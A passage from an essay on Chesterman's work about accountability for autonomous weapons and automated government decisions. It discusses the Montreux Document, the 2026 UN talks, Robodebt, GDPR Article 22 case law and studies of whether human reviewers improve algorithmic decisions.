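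States then tried to ban mercenaries. A 1989 convention defined them partly as people motivated to fight "essentially by the desire for private gain". Few states signed it, and the motive was very hard to prove.

The Swiss government and the ICRC took a different approach, which led to the Montreux Document of 2008. It concentrates on the state that hires a private military company. The state keeps its duties under international law when it outsources the work, and it is barred from outsourcing some tasks at all. Chesterman concludes that certain functions are "inherently governmental", so a state cannot transfer them to contractors or machines.

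For weapons, the lesson is to regulate the state that uses the machine instead of defining what goes on inside it, because autonomy, like a mercenary's motive, is hard to pin down. Müller points out that autonomy is a matter of degree, so the boundary of any ban would be hard to draw. A government that remains responsible for every attack gains nothing by claiming that its drone is only partly autonomous.

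The analogy between contractors and machines is weaker on individual responsibility. Unlike a machine, a contractor can refuse an order and can be tried for war crimes. Replacing a human soldier with a machine therefore removes a possible defendant. State responsibility does not make up for this, because a state can pay reparations but cannot go to prison or face a moral choice. The Montreux Document is not legally binding, and it bans outsourcing only for tasks that humanitarian law expressly assigns to state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. Chesterman needs his moral argument to show that killing is also a task states must keep.

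A human commander might be prosecuted under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This would stop senior officers from blaming the person or machine that carried out the attack. But the doctrine normally requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. It is also hard to show what a commander should have known about a system that behaves unpredictably. According to Zerilli, Chesterman acknowledges in the book that war crimes committed with autonomous weapons are difficult to prosecute.

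Chesterman cites a more direct proposal by the Chinese scholars Li Qiang and Xie Dan. They would make the commander or official who decides to use a fully autonomous weapon personally responsible for any serious violations that follow. This resembles British law on self-driving cars, which assigns responsibility to a company in advance. The proposal would ensure that there is always someone to prosecute, but it could mean convicting an officer of a war crime for an error that no careful person would have foreseen. Making a company pay for such an error is much easier to justify.

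### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Zerilli asks why accountability should matter more than survival. He thinks it would be rational to prefer a low chance of being killed by a machine to a high chance of being killed by someone who has wrestled with their conscience. In time, people might see accidental deaths from such machines the way they see deaths from earthquakes, as nobody's fault.

According to Zerilli, Chesterman puts human accountability above any gain in performance. This assumes that no number of lives saved could outweigh the loss of a responsible human, which is a lot to ask of the civilians who would bear the extra risk. It also assumes that humans who kill grapple with their decisions and answer for them. If soldiers often shoot in panic and armies rarely prosecute them, the alternative to the machine is a very imperfect human system.

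Sparrow gives Chesterman some support. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by showing that others kill three. Sparrow therefore argues that machines should be held to a standard of perfection rather than to the average soldier's record. But commanders also know that some of the soldiers they send into battle will break the law, so if expected violations rule out machines, they seem to rule out soldiers too.

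Sparrow is more persuasive about choice. Civilians may well prefer robots to badly trained troops, but they are choosing under threat from an army they never invited. Their preference does not show that the army may use either. Zerilli's example is also limited because it treats the number of attacks as fixed. Sparrow warns that robotic weapons could make war more likely by sparing the attacker's own troops. A machine that makes fewer mistakes per attack could then kill more civilians in total.

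Zerilli's comparison with earthquakes goes too far, since people choose to build a weapon and decide how much testing it needs. If nobody had to answer for its mistakes, its makers and users would have less reason to reduce them. So accountability is useful even to someone who cares only about saving lives. This supports keeping humans responsible, but not Chesterman's stronger claim that accountability must come first whatever the consequences. If a well-tested weapon killed far fewer civilians and a named officer answered for its use, Zerilli would have the better case as far as civilians are concerned. The remaining objection would be Sparrow's, that using the weapon disrespects even the enemy soldiers it may lawfully kill.

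### Diplomacy and deployment in 2026

In August 2026 Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed a joint appeal from three years earlier. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). They asked for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban. The appeal supports the position of Human Rights Watch, whose treaty would also ban the targeting of people while allowing some other autonomous weapons.

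States discussed the matter in Geneva that November, at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding.

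That result gives campaigners a drafting process but no ban. It fits Chesterman's 2019 observation that states better able to build autonomous weapons tend to oppose them less. He thought a treaty without the leading military powers would be "posturing at best". Human Rights Watch wants negotiations in a forum that decides by vote, which could produce a treaty sooner but probably without those powers. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a mixed precedent because many countries accepted the ban but, as Chesterman notes, many military powers still use the mines.

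The ICRC has continued to press for human control. During the conference, its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve it. Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities beyond its limits (ICRC 2026). This is close to the argument Chesterman keeps, although he does not go as far as the ICRC's 2018 position that a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature.

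US policy is closer to Anderson and Waxman's position. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation, and the directive does not require a human to approve every attack. Its scope is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

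The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the guidance that followed two months later. The plan shows that the military wants these weapons, but it is not evidence for Arkin's claim that they would fight more lawfully.

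Sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons have been used in battle. As of August, the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed any use. In November, ABC News reported activists' claims that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few cases. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that such weapons cause daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. This carries more weight than a campaigner's claim because Blanchard is a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but the article does not identify particular weapons or attacks. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since a drone that a pilot guides towards a target and that then homes in by itself could be classed as autonomous or not.

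None of these accounts compares the drones' mistakes with those of soldiers, which is the evidence Arkin would need to support his case. They do show why armies want the weapons. Ukraine is short of infantry and hopes to arm more of its ground robots, which so far mostly carry supplies and evacuate people. Blanchard adds that an autonomous weapon can keep working after it loses contact with its user. Nobody can then supervise it or call it off, so a human must grapple with the decision to kill before launch.

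## Which public decisions need a human

Chesterman's third problem concerns the power governments use every day over taxes, benefits, licences and punishment. A company that automates small loans or customer complaints needs an efficient result, while a public authority also needs a legitimate process. People who dislike a lender can try another, but they cannot choose a different tax office.

Chesterman makes this claim most strongly in *From Ethics to Law* (2023). He argues that such decisions are legitimate because the public can hold someone to account for them, and that being correct is not enough to make them legitimate. A program therefore should not replace politicians and judges on questions of individual rights, even if it decided better than they do.

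When Chesterman worries about treating people purely as means, he seems to be concerned that a claimant will be processed cheaply without anyone considering their situation. But a clerk applying a rulebook to a pile of forms may not consider it either. Accountability better distinguishes the clerk from a machine, because a manager or a court can question the clerk afterwards.

### Rules, predictions and Robodebt

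Some programs apply rules that people wrote, for example by adding up a claimant's income and comparing it with a limit. These programs can misstate the law. Others infer an answer from past data, such as old fraud cases used to predict which new claims are fraudulent, and can repeat past mistakes systematically. Chesterman cites a tool that Amazon trained on ten years of data to screen job applications. The company shut it down after programmers found that it marked down applications from women. With complex models, nobody may be able to say what produced a decision, so whoever hears an appeal has little to examine.

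Chesterman's article is mostly about prediction, but its main example of official failure is a rule-following program. In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since 2010. The software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives them A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so they appear to have hidden income while they were unemployed.

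Writing in 2019, Chesterman described the software's rules as incomplete versions of complex legal provisions, and said that about one in five people had wrongly received debt notices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that averaging was not only inaccurate but also broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. Officials had therefore chosen a faulty method, which a more careful translation of the Act into code would have ruled out. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based even partly on them. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received notices. The government later agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of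 illegal Robodebt scheme*.

It is less clear how much a human reviewer would have helped. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm". The scheme's first online phase had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them, according to a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). But that phase accounted for only 220,439 reviews, while the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists about 929,000 more in two later phases. An officer instructed to average incomes would have produced the same unlawful debts, but more slowly.

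People higher up could have stopped the scheme. The Commission examined how officials set aside concerns about its legality. Australia's anti-corruption commission has since found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to it, as the ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek acknowledged in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. This supports Chesterman's 2023 view that humans abdicating responsibility for decisions is a bigger problem in automated government than machines making them.

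### When the law asks for a human

Some statutes expressly give a decision to a person. In *Groves v HMRC* (2018), a British taxpayer facing a charge for filing late objected that a computer had generated his notice to file a return. The notice carried no signature or name, and the statute said that it must come from "an officer of the Board". The judge read this as "a real 'flesh and blood' officer".

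The case is a weak basis for a general principle because it depended on the wording of one statute, and Parliament soon changed the law. The Finance Act 2020 allows the tax authority to issue such notices by computer, and it also applies to past notices.

European law goes further by giving people a right, under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

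For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. According to a recital, which explains the regulation but is not binding, these should include human intervention. Public authorities normally act under a law, so the binding text gives its weakest guarantee of human involvement in the cases that matter most to Chesterman.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large loophole, because an organisation could have a person approve whatever the computer proposed. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court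 also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The same reasoning could plausibly cover a benefits office that routinely follows a fraud score, although the court did not say how strong the reliance must be.

In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

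Legislators have instead been moving to allow more automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. It does at least address token reviewers, by treating a decision as fully automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement.

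### Duties the state must keep

In chapter 4 of *We, the Robots?*, Chesterman looks for limits on delegation in two older areas of law. The first is the non-delegable duty. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a girl who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. It held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence because the authority kept its duty to take care of pupils.

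An inherently governmental function is more restrictive, because the state must do the work itself. Chesterman applied this idea to mercenaries, and the book extends it to software. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *Can the robot procure for you?*, quotes Chesterman's conclusion that some decisions need a human "actively participating" in them. To identify these decisions, Chesterman borrows from US guidance on government contractors, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's Policy Letter 11-01.

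That guidance reserves a function for federal employees if it involves exercising sovereign power, or using discretion to commit the government to one course of action where existing rules allow several. Contractors may prepare options for an official, but they must not do work so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that the official has no real choice left. This last restriction suits AI well because it depends on how much choice the official still has, not on whether an official signed the form.

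The analogy is imperfect. Governments restrict contractors partly because contractors have commercial interests, which an agency's software does not. But an agency can question a contractor about a recommendation, which may be impossible with an opaque model.

### A benefit, a sentence and a purchase

Suppose a benefit depends only on age and income, and nobody disputes the facts. The US test would not require an official, because the rules leave no choice to make. Chesterman's 2023 wording is broader. It would reserve for office-holders governmental functions that affect individual rights and obligations. Read literally, this could apply to every pension payment. He probably does not intend that, since one of his reasons for rejecting a complete ban on government algorithms is that it might cover simple arithmetic.

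A human matters more when the facts are disputed, when the law calls for judgement about something like hardship, or when the state demands money back. The requirements in New Zealand's Algorithm Charter similarly increase with the likelihood and severity of harm. For the highest risks, they include an avenue for appeal and a clear explanation of the role humans played. Chesterman approves of this approach but thinks people should also be able to identify the officials responsible and hold them to account politically.

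Criminal sentencing is Chesterman's clearest example of a decision that needs a human. The judge has wide discretion, and the defendant may lose years of freedom. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (2022), he argues that a program trained on old cases predicts a decision instead of making one, much as a forecaster predicts the weather. A judge can decide that earlier sentences were too harsh, but a program that predicts what judges usually do repeats the harshness. He therefore considers it illegitimate to rely on opaque sentencing recommendations, even if they are accurate.

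Courts already use such tools as aids. Chinese systems warn judges when a proposed judgment departs significantly from past cases, and a district of Suzhou has tested software that drafts a judgment, including the sentence, with one click. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score if they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive. On Chesterman's view, the Suzhou draft is more troubling than the Wisconsin score because it leaves the judge less to do.

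Government purchasing is a less obvious candidate. Sanchez-Graells noticed that the US guidance lists parts of it, including deciding what to buy and awarding contracts, as inherently governmental. He concludes that US agencies arguably cannot leave some purchasing decisions to AI, unless a legal fiction attributes the AI's decisions to a federal employee. Britain's 2020 change to tax notices came close to such a fiction. With a fiction like this, a losing bidder would know whom to blame, but that employee might know nothing about the decision.

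Purchasing also shows that the borrowed test depends more on discretion than on harm to individuals. Software could reorder paper under an existing contract, because officials have already chosen the supplier and the price. Choosing who builds a hospital involves judgements about quality and risk, and the public needs someone to question if the money is wasted. Nobody is treated as a mere means in either case, so Chesterman's two reasons for keeping humans involved do not always apply together.

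### Facial recognition

The facial recognition bans that Zerilli thought misplaced belong to this part of the scheme. Legitimacy and morality still overlap in Chesterman's 2023 chapter, which puts the EU's planned ban on live biometric identification in public under both headings.

Zerilli is right about the muddle, but moving the bans to the moral category would not fully solve it. San Francisco's 2019 ban stopped the police from using facial recognition even if an officer checked every match and decided what to do next. The objection was largely to mass surveillance, which would remain even if humans made all the decisions. The EU law as adopted combines a ban with human approval. It prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public but allows exceptions, such as searching for an abducted child, which normally need approval from a court or independent authority.

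Chesterman's categories still describe different reasons for not handing a decision to a machine, but they work badly for sorting laws, since one law may have several reasons behind it. They also leave out objections to powers that the state perhaps should not have at all.

### Whether human reviewers help

Chesterman himself raises the hardest problem for his position. He says in the book that some decisions need a human in the loop, but he warns in the article that people who routinely approve a computer's proposals soon begin "rubber-stamping" them. If that usually happens, his requirement would make an official formally responsible but add little actual judgement. It therefore depends on whether reviewers can exercise enough independent judgement to make a decision theirs.

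In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they generally rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests people often cannot. He argues that these policies can do harm by making a bad tool look safe and shifting the blame to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned, and submit both for public review.

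An experiment from the European Commission's research centre supports Chesterman. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The choices were simulated and the jobs were in the private sector, but a benefits officer checking a risk score has a similar task.

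*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The last group were civil servants. Participants showed no sign of deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert giving the same advice. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory benefit checks and may have been unusually alert.

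Some of the best evidence comes from real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, apparently because they had other information about the families. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac) found that Virginia judges often departed from a sentencing tool, for example by giving young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores implied.

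*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial of about 1,900 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing the court a risk assessment did not make its decisions significantly more accurate, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. Human judgement was therefore worth keeping in that court, but there was little reason to use the algorithm.

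These studies differ too much in task and method to settle the question, but they suggest that reviewers add more when they have information the software lacks and real authority to disagree. A judge who has heard the defendant meets both conditions, while an official who sees only a score and an approval button probably does not. The number of cases also matters. Lee and Lim, in The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough when AI starts acting for us* (2026), point out that an employee might genuinely review 10 AI decisions a day but cannot review 10,000. They propose that people set limits for the whole system, test it, and step in when something looks wrong.

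That is sensible for large numbers of routine payments, but it gives Chesterman only part of what he wants. It identifies people who answer for the system, yet a claimant may never reach anyone who has considered their case. Robodebt also had ministers and senior officials in charge of the whole system, and they kept it running.

### Consistent machines and arbitrary officials

The opposing view is that a consistent machine with a right of appeal would be fairer than many officials. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. It is hard to see how a process can be legitimate when so much depends on who hears the case. Chesterman accepts that automation may sometimes be better than human carelessness, corruption or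 whim.

Chesterman could reply that asylum seekers at least know which judge refused them and can ask a higher court to examine the reasons. This supports having a human hear the appeal, but not necessarily having one make the first decision. The case for automation seems stronger for a simple benefit claim, because an automatic payment arrives sooner and an official can spend the time saved on disputed cases. It is weaker for a criminal sentence or an asylum claim, because treating similar cases alike is fair only if the program recognises which cases are relevantly similar, and the parties often disagree about that.

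Robodebt shows the risk of relying on appeals. People could challenge their debts at a tribunal, yet the scheme lasted for more than four years. Recipients had to prove that they had reported their income correctly, sometimes for periods many years earlier. When individuals won, the department kept using the same method on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that the benefits agency alert senior officials to important ones. It also called for automated decisions to come with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published rules and algorithms, and for a body to audit them.

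The government promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in November 2023. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General has been given the job of developing it. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill in 2026 that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. She argues in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new tools for aged care and disability support leave staff little capacity to override the computer. If so, a right of appeal may not be enough there, because some of the people affected will be too ill or frail to use it.
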